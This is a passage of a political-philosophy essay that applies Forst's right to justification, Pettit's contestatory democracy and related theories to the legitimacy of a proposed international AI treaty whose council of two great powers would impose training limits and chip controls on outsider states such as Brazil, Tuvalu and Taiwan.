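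In *Can Justice Dethrone Democracy in the European Union?*, Danny Nicol replies to Neyer by questioning his assumption that EU policy contains a justice nobody can contest. Nicol argues that democracy is how a political community tells justice from injustice. Neyer answers in *Who's Afraid of Justice?* (2012) that the supranational layer needs a standard independent of democracy. He has a point, because a majority of states could treat a minority badly, and the minority would want a standard other than the vote to appeal to. But Nicol's objection is hard to answer for AI rules. Governments disagree about how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against the loss of a technology that might make a poor country richer. An arbiter would have to take a side, and Neyer's argument does not explain why the losing states should accept that the arbiter's view of justice is better than their own.

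### How much Forst asks for

Forst rejects the choice that Neyer offers. In his 2011 paper discussing the cake, he treats the supposed conflict between democracy and justice as a dogma, because he understands democracy as the practice in which people justify the norms they live under. They must take part in it as active subjects, "not just in mente or in proxy or expert discourses." In the case of an AI treaty, a drafter might imagine what Kenya would say, a friendly power might speak for Kenya, or a panel of specialists might settle the matter. Any of these could produce a good rule, but Forst would object that Kenya had not helped to make it. The same objection seems to apply to Neyer's independent arbiter, at least if Kenya is offered nothing else.

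Forst demands more in his paper on basic rights. He says that other people may not settle whether someone has equal status unless that person can take part, and that each person has a right to be an equal co-author of the norms that define this status. Other laws, like the laundry room's quiet hours, need only a fair procedure, which in this paper means a democratic one.

A qualified veto belongs with basic norms, where a good objection is supposed to prevail however few people raise it. In ordinary law-making, good reasons often do not settle the question, so people need a share in the procedure, which normally means a vote. The exact number in a limit on AI training is an example. Argument might narrow the choice to a range, but even if every number in that range is reasonable, that does not explain why Washington and Beijing should choose. States could also fairly agree to rotate seats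 or let a technical panel decide, but they would still need a say in that agreement.

Forst's right to justification therefore requires more than a vote where basic standing is at stake, and something at least close to a vote elsewhere. As he formulates it, the right gives little support for offering states less than this.

Gosepath (2001), in *Democracy out of Reason?*, doubts Forst's claim that democracy follows from a right to reciprocal and general justification. The right yields a test of hypothetical consent, and in his view an argument from self-government cannot derive democracy from that test because it relies heavily on the possibility of consensus and neglects disagreement. When 97 states outvote 96, the 96 live under a rule they opposed, and it is odd to call them its authors. Forst can answer that they may accept the rule as legitimate without thinking it the best one. This helps,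 but their reason for accepting it is then the fairness of the procedure, and reciprocity and generality explain better why nobody may silence a state than why a majority may overrule it.

For now, Forst also accepts much less than authorship of the rules, since he already counts effective contestation as democratic progress. He means cases where others expose a privilege as unjustified, mobilise against it and force its holders to give it up. He says this differs only in degree from making a country more democratic. Against Pettit, he still wants authorship because he thinks people can avoid domination structurally only if they can both write rules and challenge them.

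Forst and Neyer could therefore welcome the same appeals panel for chip licences. Neyer might regard the panel, together with honest reasons, as roughly what justice requires. Forst would see it as an improvement but would still hold that Malaysia has a claim to help write the rules. However, Forst speaks of degrees without saying how long a state may fairly have to wait between being able to contest a rule and being able to help write it, so a rule-maker who wanted to stop at the panel could go on describing it as progress.

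### Border controls, and a democratic minimum for AI

Political theorists have already argued at length about border control, one kind of rule that states make for people who cannot vote on it. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), Arash Abizadeh argues that a state must justify its border regime to foreigners, and not only to its own citizens, as is usually assumed. He starts from a principle that democrats accept at home, that a state must justify its coercive power democratically to everyone over whom it exercises that power. Border guards, fences and the threat of detention coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so the state must justify them in institutions where both can take part. He concludes that a democratic state has no right to control its borders unilaterally, though it might have such control legitimately if institutions that included outsiders had granted it.

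David Miller disputes the step about coercion in his reply, *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010). He argues that coercing someone means forcing her to do a particular thing. Turning her back at the border only prevents her from doing one thing, and as long as her other options are adequate, she still runs her own life. Abizadeh holds that a threat of force puts her under another's will even when she has plenty of other options. Miller still accepts, in *Strangers in Our Midst* (2016), that a state owes relevant reasons to the people it turns away. He therefore offers a coherent version of the position that outsiders can claim reasons but no vote.

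AI rules fall on both sides of Miller's distinction between prevention and coercion. A refusal to sell chips looks like prevention, while a training limit that a foreign air force enforces looks like coercion by anyone's definition. Controls that apply after a sale are harder to place. If the owner of a Malaysian data centre rents out his chips to a Chinese company without American permission, he faces a penalty for using his own property in his own country, which is much closer to coercion than to prevention. Miller could therefore say that the country that cannot buy chips is owed only reasons, but his distinction gives him no ground for saying the same of the data-centre owner. Abizadeh's principle would give both the owner and the country under the training limit a claim to participate.

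Eva Erman and Markus Furendal apply the demand for participation to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022). They object that people who discuss good AI governance mostly mean good outcomes and pay too little attention to procedure. They assume that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, roughly that the people under an authority can take part as equals in shaping what it does. Much of the global AI governance they examine falls short of this. If they are right, no stated rationale, even a true one about preventing extinction, could by itself make MIRI's Executive Council legitimate.

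Because the paper starts by assuming the minimum, it will not persuade someone who, like Neyer, doubts that democracy is possible beyond the state. But it does show that anyone who defends reasons without votes has to explain why good outcomes and good arguments should be enough in global AI governance when almost nobody thinks they are enough in domestic politics.

### Whether reasons protect the weak

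A weak state may suspect that a right to reasons mostly benefits whoever is best at producing them. Powerful governments have more lawyers and technical staff, and can make a self-serving rule sound like a public service. Forst is aware of this, and in his theory of power the powerful get their way by giving people reasons.

Forst (2015), in *Noumenal Power*, defines power as the capacity of one agent to motivate another to think or do something they otherwise would not. He calls it noumenal because it works in thought, by changing what people take to be reasons. In this paper he uses "justification" purely descriptively, for whatever someone in fact accepts as a good enough reason, including a lie, a religious tradition or a threat. Pointing a gun at a man gives him a reason to hand over his wallet. If he stops taking the threat seriously, the robber can still shoot him but has lost power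 over him. Likewise, a government with tanks loses its power when the crowd is no longer afraid and the drivers refuse to fire.

Power of this kind can also narrow what people are able to object to, because whoever has it can shape the reasons available to others or even "seal off" the space in which they reason. Rainer Forst thinks social structures often rest on the belief that there is no alternative to them, and that their everyday working reinforces this belief. A foreign ministry convinced that only two governments could ever supervise AI safely would not ask for a seat, and its silence would look like consent.

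Forst's remedy is again the basic structure of justification, where people subject to power can expose unspoken justifications and reject faulty ones. In *The Right to Justification*, he also wants global arrangements to be subject to a veto by the people worst off under them. Critics doubt that exchanging reasons can solve a problem that itself consists of reasons.

In a published conversation with Forst in 2014, the American critical theorist Amy Allen argued, following Michel Foucault, that power can act on bodies and emotions directly, without working through a person's beliefs. Forst replies that power disciplines a body through categories and supposed truths that a person accepts about herself, such as ideas of what a decent woman does. Allen's broader worry is that power produces practical reason itself, so the faculty people use to test justifications is not independent of what it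 tests. This worry readily applies to states, because officials who learned about AI policy from the rule-makers' own experts may never think of the objection that would succeed.

*A Feminist Engagement with Forst's Transnational Justice* raises the related problem of adaptive preferences, in which people who have little come to want little. Using examples of sexual and gender-based violence across borders, it finds a tension between Forst's ideal of justification and the non-ideal conditions in which people would have to use it. Lois McNay's *The limits of justification* (2016) questions whether Forst's theory can examine itself as he claims, since it treats only justification as basic. She also thinks, broadly, that critics of oppression have to disclose experiences for which nobody yet has an argument.

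Forst (2018) grants part of this in *Noumenal power revisited*, a reply to other critics. He says he had never claimed that people can always question their social relations, and he accepts that domination can shield a set of justifications from criticism, at least for a time. The concession matters for any scheme that gives outsiders a complaints procedure and treats a lack of complaints as success.

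Sameer Bajaj and Enzo Rossi make a different objection in *Noumenal Power, Reasons, and Justification* (2018). They read Forst as arguing that power moves people by reasons, that reasons work only if people recognise them, that recognition requires justification, and that power therefore requires justification. They reject the step from recognition to justification. Someone who obeys because he fears the secret police recognises a good reason to obey, but nobody has justified the regime to him. They also find it odd that, on Forst's definition, jailing a lawbreaker counts as a failure of the state's power.

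Much of this disagreement is verbal. In Forst's descriptive sense, fear of the secret police counts as a justification that the man accepts. Forst did not reply to Bajaj and Rossi in the 2018 paper, but he says there that a descriptive theory cannot ground a normative one, and so concedes that being under power does not by itself give anyone a right to justification. On the jail, he says people mostly use physical force to affect the thoughts of the victim or of onlookers. A strike on one country's data centre might coerce nobody inside it and still be an exercise of power over every other government with similar plans.

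Their second argument is more damaging. They imagine Maxine, who supports a tax because it best respects everyone's right to justification, and Shivani, a utilitarian, who opposes it because it fails to maximise welfare. If Maxine still insists on the tax, she seems to be projecting her reasons onto Shivani, which Forst forbids. She might answer that Shivani cannot argue against the right to justification without relying on it. But Forst himself criticised Habermas for this type of argument, because it shows how people must justify claims if they want to argue, not that they ought to justify them. He adds that people need a practical insight into their duty to justify. Bajaj and Rossi find this insight obscure and point out that someone can argue rationally without it.

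Some people who write about AI take a position like Shivani's. An official who cares only about reducing the expected number of deaths may see no point in asking whether a ban is reciprocal, and an excluded state that insists on reciprocity would be holding him to a standard he rejects. Bajaj and Rossi conclude that those who accept the right to justification cannot avoid privileging it. This seems correct, but it is no reason to prefer votes, because the official may reject political equality just as firmly, and a defender of one state, one vote would also be imposing a standard on him.

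Weak states can combine their votes. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, has 134 members, more than two thirds of the UN's membership, so in an assembly with equal votes it could defeat a proposal without giving good reasons. Objections do not add up in this way, because their merit does not depend on how many governments raise them. Votes are therefore most useful to weak states when many of them agree, while a qualified veto is most useful to a weak state on its own, provided that an honest judge hears its objection.

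Without such a judge, Forst's own account gives little reason to expect that being right will be enough. He describes ending privileges as requiring both exposure of the bad justification and what he calls "justifiable counterpower". A state with only a good argument against a chip rule must find that counterpower, perhaps in allies, a court, or minerals that the chip-makers need.

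## Whether the justification is owed to states, peoples or persons

Forst's right to justification belongs to individuals, but governments make the agreements on AI. If a Kenyan disagreed with her government about superintelligence, it would still object to an agreement, or sign it, in her name. Whether she could complain depends on whether the right belongs to her state, to the Kenyan people as a body, or to her.

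### States as equals

International law favours states as the recipients of justification. Article 2 of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, so anyone who wants to bind Kenya deals with whoever governs Kenya. There are good reasons for this, since only a government can admit inspectors or close a data centre, and a great power that could choose which governments deserved a justification would probably favour its allies.

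Equality also protects a state's freedom to stay out. The philosopher Thomas Christiano prefers an association of democratic states, which negotiate agreements under free and fair conditions, to a world parliament. A state that a parliament would always outvote can refuse to sign such agreements. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, also opposes a world parliament but thinks Christiano misses the main reason against it. He argues that if countries can treat one another justly by limiting their dealings, so that none threatens the others' basic interests, they have no duty to live under common rules and may choose whether to join.

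Trade in chips might fit this description, but the danger MIRI fears does not, because no country could escape it by keeping to itself. Lefkowitz allows for such cases, and names climate policy as perhaps one of very few matters in which everyone on Earth has a significant and roughly equal stake. If a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, AI is another. That would be a strong reason to deny states the freedom to stay out of common rules, but no reason to leave those rules to the United States and China, since Lefkowitz thinks equal interests in a matter that needs common rules support an equal say.

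Those interests belong to people, however, and states represent people unevenly. Tuvalu has around ten thousand inhabitants and India more than 1.4 billion, so with one vote per state a Tuvaluan's share of a vote is over 100,000 times an Indian's. Lefkowitz also points out that when democratic governments negotiate with each other, they may present only the views of their country's majority. A government that holds no free elections need not present even the majority's views.

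### Peoples and the governments that speak for them

Philip Pettit is a leading defender of republicanism, the view that people are free when nobody holds uncontrolled power over them. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), he defines a people as the individuals whom a state rules by coercion within a territory and claims to speak for. They need not share a language or an ethnicity, and the state may be as rudimentary as a tribal authority.

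Pettit thinks the domination of a state is bad only because citizens who control their government lose some of that control when it has to please a foreign power. His test is whether the representatives of different peoples can talk straight to each other, with none of them forced to sound like a supplicant or entitled to sound like a master. A Malaysian official who has to ask Washington to license chips for a Malaysian data centre is close to being a supplicant.

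Pettit would protect only a people's "sovereign liberties", the choices that all peoples can make at the same time. He excludes one-sided contributions to global harms such as climate change or antibiotic resistance. Racing to build superintelligence would presumably be excluded too, if it is as dangerous as MIRI believes, but buying chips for a hospital's diagnostic models would not. States would have to agree on the list of these liberties through long debate, so no great power could set it alone.

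Many governments do not really speak for their peoples. In *Legitimate International Institutions* (2010), Pettit argues that a body made up of states can hardly represent the world's peoples if some of its members do not represent their own, which he calls the membership problem. He responds by giving legitimate states a better status than others. *The Domination of States* (Gädeke 2016) explains Pettit's criteria. A representative state provides basic services and answers to its citizens through such means as elections and contestation. Pettit also counts as legitimate some undemocratic states that are effective and do not oppress anyone, because their decisions may still match what their citizens want. Oppressive and ineffective states have no claim of their own against outside domination. Pettit thinks it would be madness to give them one, since it could protect mass murder, and he would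 even approve of some outside control over governments that fail their people.

John Rawls had drawn a similar line in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He wrote of peoples rather than states because states had traditionally claimed a right to go to war for their own interests and to treat their subjects as they pleased. His society of peoples includes liberal democracies and "decent" regimes, which are peaceful, respect basic human rights and consult their members through groups. People in a decent regime do not have equal votes, but they can dissent, and officials must take their dissent seriously and give a conscientious reply. Rawls thought that liberal peoples should treat such a regime as an equal, even though he did not consider it fully just.

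Rawls accepts consultation without equal votes only inside a country, so he does not support an AI council of two governments that consults other states without giving them a vote. One of his principles for relations between peoples is that they are equal and are parties to the agreements that bind them. He considers the objection that a hierarchical regime has no business demanding equality abroad. He replies that a government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals even though only the first has a hierarchy.

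Gädeke, who works in the same republican tradition as Pettit, thinks he still leaves out too many states. She imagines a dictatorship dominated by a far stronger neighbour. Young guerrillas overthrow the dictator and try to set up a free state, but they can carry out only reforms the neighbour likes or does not care about. The neighbour was therefore limiting the whole people before the revolution too, because even subjects who control nothing keep the power to take over their state and remake it. She rejects the reply that foreign domination might do such people more good than harm, because it treats domination as a single act with good or bad effects, when it is a lasting relation of power. Gädeke concludes that the international order has to recognise every state as a member.

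Her example has a close parallel in MIRI's draft. If a dictator signed the agreement and then fell, the withdrawal terms would mean that his elected successors could not leave and still keep control of the country's large chip clusters. There is a good reason for these terms, since a state that could leave freely could leave to build what the agreement forbids. Even so, the dictator's signature would bind people who never controlled him.

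### Groups that form around a rule

Forst doubts that the peoples inside existing borders are always the right groups to start from. A *demos* (plural *demoi*) is a people as a political body, and in his 2011 paper Forst argues that demoi form around existing relations of rule or domination, many of which cross borders. Some demoi are subject to outside power, some profit from it, and some are in both positions. His example is the European Union, whose policies on farming, the environment and migration affect people far outside it. Migrants, neighbouring states and distant regions make up what he calls demoi of subjection, so a state can belong to such a group alongside individuals. James Bohman, another theorist of multiple demoi, keeps existing political communities as the basic units and lets them combine into larger ones.

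The American chip rule seems to create a demos of this kind. It might include the owner of a data centre in Malaysia, an engineer in Singapore whose employer has its headquarters in Shenzhen, and a Brazilian researcher whose university is waiting for a licensed shipment. They are all subject to the same decisions in Washington, and no government represents all of them. MIRI's draft would create a larger demos, made up of everyone who wanted to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Some would be Americans, who can vote their government out, and others would be Chinese, who cannot. If persons hold the right, people can be excluded from a decision even when their own government is one of the two that make it.

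Forst (2001), in *Towards a critical theory of transnational justice*, bases his whole account on a universal right of individuals, but applies it both within and between states. He does not want to abolish states, and a government's complaint can still express what its citizens would say.

But the world's chip users have no elected representative, and a group that social scientists have identified may not know that it exists. Well-funded organisations could claim to represent such a group. Rule-makers who disliked a government's objection could also bypass it and address more agreeable citizens, which would leave weak states worse off than sovereign equality does. Lefkowitz mentions a possible compromise in which states keep the choice of whether to join an agreement, while the people living under it directly elect the officials who develop its rules.

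### What each answer changes in practice

| Who holds the right | Whom the rule-makers must address | Who may object | Whether a government's acceptance settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | The recognised government | That government | Yes, for everyone it governs |
| Peoples | The government, and the population as well where the government does not represent it | A representative government; for Gädeke, every state | Only if the people control the government |
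| Persons | Everyone subject to the rule, in terms they can follow | Any of them, alone or in groups that cross borders | No, though it may be good evidence |

Whether the justification is owed to states, peoples or persons matters least for a democracy outside the agreement. Suppose Brazil's Congress debated MIRI's draft and rejected it. Whether states or peoples hold the right, the rule-makers would owe the Brazilian government an answer to its objections. If Brazil later joined, Brazilians who had opposed the treaty would be like anyone who loses a fair vote, except that they would have had no vote on the Council's later amendments. A Brazilian majority also could not accept a risk on behalf of Peruvians. If Brazil stayed out and trained AI models above the treaty's limit, it would owe its neighbours reasons, just as the treaty's members owe reasons to Brazil.

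### An authoritarian government that objects

Suppose a dictatorship objects to the limit, even though the limit would protect its subjects from catastrophe and might keep a powerful surveillance tool out of the regime's hands. If states hold the right, this objection counts as much as Brazil's. On Pettit's view it has no standing of its own, but he would still want others to argue with the regime. He notes that most states claim to speak for their people and to want a world of equally free peoples. Even if a regime makes these claims hypocritically, other governments can hold it to them, and it loses influence if it openly stops caring about them.

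Forst's criteria handle the case better because they test the objection, not the person who raises it. A complaint about a privilege, like Kenya's, is equally good whether a dictator or a democrat makes it, and a request for a privilege is equally bad. But a signature is evidence of what a people would accept only if they had some control over the person who signed. An unrepresentative government therefore seems able to raise its people's objections but not to waive them.

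This does not entitle outsiders to decide what the dictator's subjects want. The subjects may well be better off under the limit, but reciprocity of reasons forbids others to assume that they agree, and it may be dangerous for them to speak. Rule-makers could ask exiles, banned parties and journalists, though these are imperfect witnesses. Pettit adds that international interventions should rest on widely recognised standards, such as established human rights, rather than on contestable ideals. Limits on AI training are not yet such a standard.

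Lefkowitz argues that some authority can be legitimate without anyone's consent. Following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, he holds that people should defer to a law if they would better act on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by trusting their own judgement. This might be true of a ruler with a badly biased view of the risk. But Lefkowitz also requires that people be able to tell when a law meets this standard, which would be difficult if it came from a Council of two governments that need not open its debates to anyone else.

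A preference for representative governments would also be awkward for the Council itself, since no halt could work without China, a one-party state. Reciprocity of content bars the rule-makers from dismissing other governments' objections as unrepresentative while treating Beijing's decisions as binding on the world.

### A government that cannot follow the debate

A government may represent its people well and still be unable to follow the technical debate. Tuvalu elects its parliament and has a seat at the United Nations, but its civil service probably has no one who can judge the reasons for setting a training limit at 10^24 operations rather than 10^25. If states hold the right, the rule-makers have done their duty once the foreign ministry receives the written justification, and they may take its silence as agreement.

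Pettit's proposals for weaker states would help here, although he has other kinds of weakness in mind. He wants outside support to restore a state's own capacity instead of leaving it dependent, and he recommends that states which are weak in some respect join together against stronger ones. Pacific island countries could jointly hire experts who answered to them. Advice from the coalition that wrote the rules would be cheaper, but the advisers would work for the coalition whose case they were explaining.

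If persons hold the right, the explanation must also reach Tuvaluans themselves. Few people anywhere can check the number, but many can judge whether a small chance of disaster is worth accepting to avoid losing useful technology. Until Tuvaluans have had the opportunity to make that judgment, their government's silence shows very little about whether they accept the risk.

### Taiwan

Taiwan has the technical knowledge that Tuvalu lacks, but it has had no seat at the United Nations since 1971, when the General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's only legitimate representative. If UN membership decided who held the right, the United States and China could write rules for Taiwan's chip factories without owing its government a justification. Beijing, which claims the island, would speak for it on the Council.

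A defender of states could avoid this result by using another definition. The Montevideo Convention of 1933 defines a state by its population, territory, government and capacity to deal with other states, and holds that its political existence does not depend on recognition, which most governments still decline to give Taiwan. The case is easier under Pettit's definition of a people, because although Beijing and Taipei both claim to speak for Taiwan's 23 million people, only Taipei rules them, and it does so through elections. Forst can avoid the question of sovereignty altogether, since the engineers in the chip factories can demand reasons simply because the rules bind them.

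The declaration that Scher and colleagues suggest for Taiwan would give it duties without access to the dispute procedure. Other organisations have avoided this without deciding whether Taiwan is a state. The World Trade Organization admitted it in 2002 as a separate customs territory, with the right to bring cases against other members. In 2008 it brought a case against the European Communities over tariffs on information technology products, and it won in 2010.

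## Contestation without elections

Taiwan had no part in writing the European tariffs, but it won its case because an independent panel could rule against them. Pettit calls this kind of challenge contestation, and he thinks democracy depends on it as much as on elections. If he is right, an AI agreement might treat outsiders democratically without giving them votes, as long as they could challenge its rules and sometimes win.

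### Authors and editors

In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2002) argues that the purpose of democracy is to make governments act on public reasons, rather than to impose a people's collective will, as many people think. Public reasons are considerations that everyone in a debate accepts as relevant and expects the others to accept. People who share them may still weigh them differently. Where argument leaves a question open, public reasons can support a fair way of settling it, such as a majority vote, an impartial umpire or a lottery.

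A government can overlook a policy that public reasons support, which Pettit calls a false negative, or adopt one that serves only a faction, which he calls a false positive. Elections help prevent false negatives, because politicians competing for votes have a motive to find good ideas their rivals missed. They do less to prevent false positives, because a majority can vote for whatever suits it and insiders with office or money can hide what they are doing. People therefore also need to be able to challenge a decision, with some prospect of success, on the ground that public reasons do not support it.

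Pettit compares elections to writing and contestation to editing. The people as a whole write the laws, and individuals and groups edit them. A newspaper editor can control an article in three ways. She has virtual control even over a piece she prints unchanged, because she could have stopped it, and so she shares responsibility for it. She has inhibitory control when a writer expects her to object and leaves out a doubtful claim. She has interventional control when she cuts the claim herself or sends the article back.

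Citizens control their government if they have somewhere to take their objections. In one form of this, virtual control, nobody objects and the decision stands, but an objection could have changed it. This form is the easiest to claim falsely, because from outside it looks the same as having no control.

Reactive contestation responds to what a government has done or seems about to do. It includes appeals to courts, tribunals and ombudsmen, as well as protest, press criticism and questions from the parliamentary opposition. Pettit thinks campaigning movements are probably more important here than elected representatives.

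Proactive contestation sets limits in advance, much as a newspaper issues guidelines so that its editors have less to correct. A constitution can forbid the abuses that people would certainly challenge. Lawmakers can also be required to consult the public, although lobbyists may dominate the consultation. To avoid this, Pettit suggests the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people meet to study a question before they give their opinions.

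The third proactive method, which has drawn the most criticism, is to take some decisions away from politicians. In many countries a commission draws electoral boundaries, because members of parliament could hardly ignore the effect on their own seats. Central banks set interest rates for a similar reason.

### Decisions that nobody can argue with

People can challenge a decision by argument only if it rests on coherent reasons. Pettit uses this requirement to explain why a people should not govern itself mainly by referendum, and it also matters for how an AI council should vote.

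Suppose three states sit on such a council and decide each of three questions by majority vote: whether large training runs are dangerous, whether the danger would oblige existing laboratories to stop them, and whether those laboratories must in fact stop.

| | Large runs are dangerous | If they are dangerous, existing laboratories must stop | Existing laboratories must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Yes | No | No |
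| State B | No | Yes | No |
| State C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each state's answers are consistent, but the council's are not. It has decided that the runs are dangerous, that the laboratories must stop if the runs are dangerous, and that the laboratories may continue. The council cannot give an outsider a coherent reason for letting them continue, because State A and State B reached that result for incompatible reasons.

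Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure that treats all voters and issues alike can rule out inconsistent results for every combination of consistent individual views. A small organisation can notice an inconsistency and ask its members to reconsider, or let its answers to some questions settle the others, but a whole electorate cannot. Pettit concludes that the people should normally author their laws through representatives, who have at least a chance of giving a coherent account of those laws.

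MIRI's draft requires the Executive Council to decide by consensus, which removes this danger. If both members accept the first two propositions and reason consistently, both must accept the third. But great powers often reach consensus by trading. Washington might accept a looser limit on Chinese data centres in return for easier inspections, and neither concession would need a safety reason. The official explanation could then be coherent without being the reason for the decision, and an outsider who refuted it might not change the decision.

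### The case for unelected international bodies

Contestation by argument has three preconditions in Pettit's account:

- All sides must already recognise a stock of considerations as relevant, which normally builds up through a habit of public debate.
- People must be able to see what the authorities are doing and how they justify it, for example because a decision-making body has to record its reasons.
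- People on every side must be confident that whoever hears a challenge will uphold it if it deserves to succeed and reject it if it does not.

On the last condition, Pettit cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and his colleagues, who found that people tend to accept a ruling if they think the process was impartial, even if they dislike the result. An AI tribunal that was independent enough could therefore regularly rule against outsiders and still keep their trust.

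Nobody elects the officials who regulate world trade or finance, and Pettit thinks electing them would not be feasible. He considers the lack of elections less serious than it would be inside a country. Governments have to sign up to an international body and have strong reason to look for whatever good it can do, so good options are unlikely to be missed. Its officials serve limited terms, which makes it hard for a clique to take over. Because they do not face re-election, something else has to discipline them, and Pettit thinks contestation can.

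He even thinks contestation may sometimes work better between countries than within them. Governments can write an organisation's brief, insist that it work in the open, and shape the procedure for hearing complaints. They are fewer than the citizens of a country and can argue more effectively. They also have a motive to expose an organisation that departs from its brief, because their voters may blame them for failing to defend national interests.

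Outside bodies can also strengthen democracy at home. Until the mid-1990s, Tasmania kept laws that discriminated against homosexuals, and its government seemed to have majority support. Australia's federal government had joined a United Nations convention that prohibited such discrimination, and it used its treaty powers to override the state. Pettit regards this as a gain for Tasmanian democracy because an outvoted minority could still contest the laws effectively.

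Pettit says the three preconditions are achievable in an international institution that is "not dominated by a particular country or group of countries". He mentions this condition in passing, but his argument depends on it, because governments can insist on openness and fair hearings only if their consent matters to the people setting up the body. Governments also keep an authorial role in his international bodies. They found the organisation, agree on its purpose and appoint its officials, so they do much of the work that voters do at home. Pettit therefore shows how people might live under international officials they did not elect, but not that a state can do without both a vote and a part in founding the institution that governs it.

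### Equal control and the right to leave

In his later work, Pettit requires more than open reasons and a fair hearing. In his 2010 paper *Legitimate International Institutions*, he argues that international agencies can dominate the states they regulate, just as states can dominate the individuals they rule. He concludes that legitimate states should share equally in controlling these agencies, and that their control must be effective as well as formal.

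Pettit does not think a formal right to leave an agency is enough for states that dislike it. In the 2002 paper, he had already observed that once a government has joined such an arrangement, the penalties for leaving on its own may make withdrawal impossible in practice. He wrote that joining can look, on a purely electoral view of democracy, like a "slave contract" in which a people signs away its power to govern itself. The withdrawal terms in MIRI's draft are an extreme example of how hard leaving can be.

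The other difficulty in the 2010 paper is the imbalance of power between states. A charter can give every government the same share of control and still leave the weaker ones afraid to use it. If Honduras votes against the United States in an agency, it must also consider the effect on its exports and on the treatment of its migrants. The agency's procedural rules cannot remove that pressure.

Pettit's general remedy for weak states is to act together, since a powerful country finds it harder to punish forty governments than one. This seems sound for members of an organisation, who can vote as a bloc or hold up a budget. Outside states that act together have no procedure in which their numbers count. They would have to withhold something the members want, and the bargaining power this gives them may have little to do with the merits of their objection.

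*The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit 2019), a more recent restatement, compares three possible grounds for a state's legitimacy: the benefits it delivers, the merits of those who run it, and the absence of an alien will imposed on its citizens. Pettit rejects the first two because even an expert and generous government would leave people dependent on its goodwill. He holds that a state is legitimate to the extent that its citizens share equally in a discipline that controls what it does, although they need not consent to it individually or command it collectively. If the same test applies above the state, an AI council could not become legitimate by preventing a catastrophe or by having skilled scientists.

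Pettit applies this theory to citizens because they cannot easily leave. A foreign resident is formally free to go home, and in that sense the state does not hold monopoly power over her. He thinks her duty to obey its laws rests on their fairness, or on the expectations they create, not on the state's legitimacy. A state outside an ordinary treaty is freer still, since it never had to join. A state facing a worldwide training limit cannot escape it, so its relation to the council looks much more like a citizen's, and on Pettit's reasoning it would have a citizen's claim to an equal share of control.

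A defender of the council could answer that it governs only one activity, whereas a state can tax, conscript and imprison. This matters because domination over one activity is less bad than domination over a whole life. Pettit would probably not protect the liberty to race to build superintelligence. But somebody still has to decide which training runs count as racing, and the states under the limit have an interest in who decides.

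### A council of two and a state outside

If Brazil rejects MIRI's draft, as its Congress did in the earlier example, and the members enforce the training limit against it anyway, Pettit's conditions can serve as a checklist.

*Shared considerations.* This condition is partly met. Brazil is very unlikely to deny that human survival is relevant to rules about AI, and a critic could argue that a measure does not serve the draft's stated purpose of preventing superintelligence. But Brazil did not help to set that purpose. It may think that poverty or its dependence on American companies is also relevant, and the members could dismiss objections on those grounds as irrelevant.

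The draft's duties to explain amendments and protective actions help outsiders as well as members. But many disputes with Brazil would be about facts, such as whether a warehouse near Campinas contained undeclared chips. Much of the evidence would come from intelligence agencies, which seldom publish their sources.

*Trusted adjudication.* Brazil could not use the draft's dispute procedure, and the Council itself would review any strike. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States could apparently block a finding against its own strike. Tyler's results give no reason to expect Brazilians to accept such a review, even if the outcome were correct.

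The draft fails Pettit's no-domination proviso outright because two countries control the Council by design. His optimism about unelected international bodies therefore does not extend to the Council.

*Equal and effective control.* Brazil has none, and even an ordinary party has very little.

Brazil cannot contest the limit by leaving the treaty, because it never joined. Staying out usually protects a state from a treaty it dislikes, but Brazil is still subject to the limit.

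Brazil might still have some inhibitory control, since the Council would hesitate to offend a large country whose minerals or cooperation its members needed. But that restraint would come from what Brazil could withhold, and Pettit wants challenges to succeed by argument, not through force or threats. Tuvalu could make an equally good argument without having any such leverage.

On his account of political obligation, citizens of a legitimate state who oppose a law must contest it within the system, and the state ought to provide ways of doing so. If a state is illegitimate, they may seek to replace it, as long as the burden on others is acceptable. By analogy, this suggests that an outsider with no channel for its complaints would have no duty to stay within the Council's rules when opposing them. It could lobby for a rival agreement or urge members to withdraw.

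Pettit regards civil disobedience as one form of contestation that every system leaves open. A citizen publicly breaks the law and accepts the punishment, which shows that she opposes the law without rejecting the state. The analogy fails badly for AI because a government that openly trained a forbidden model in protest might create the danger that the limit exists to prevent, and its punishment could be an air strike. Because this last resort is so dangerous, the Council has a stronger reason to provide a safer one.

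Several changes would bring the draft closer to his standard:

- Non-parties could bring cases before judges whom the Council neither appointed nor could recall.
- The treaty could contain limits that the Council had no power to amend, such as a ban on strikes against civilian power stations.
- An independent commission could set the training thresholds. American and Chinese companies are close to the frontier, so their governments have an obvious interest in where the line falls, much as politicians do in the boundaries of their own districts. MIRI's Coalition Technical Body has the expertise but not the independence.

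Appeals after the event would still not be enough for every decision. A tribunal can reverse a threshold or order a country to resume chip sales. It can award compensation for a destroyed data centre, but it cannot bring back the people who died there. When the harm is irreversible, contesting a measure beforehand matters more than appealing afterwards, and outsiders would need some control over the rules of engagement before anyone used them.

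Even with all these reforms, Brazil could challenge only what others had proposed. If the Council never considered, say, a shared laboratory for medical models, Brazil would have no decision to appeal against. Pettit would reply that the boundary between writing and editing is loose. Editors who negotiate with authors sometimes become something like co-authors, and forums for complaints can become sources of proposals. He also mentions Victorian Britain, where publicised abuses in factories and on emigrant ships caused public outrage that pushed governments to pass new laws. But those officials feared the public, and a council that did not fear Brazil could listen to its idea and do nothing.

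### Forst and the place of contestation

Forst criticises the separation between authors and editors itself. In a 2013 paper, he argued that lawmaking should combine authorial and editorial control, and that people whose claims have been overlooked should be able to contest decisions inside the political process. He also thought that Pettit's republicanism treated people as passive beneficiaries of institutions that protect their freedom.

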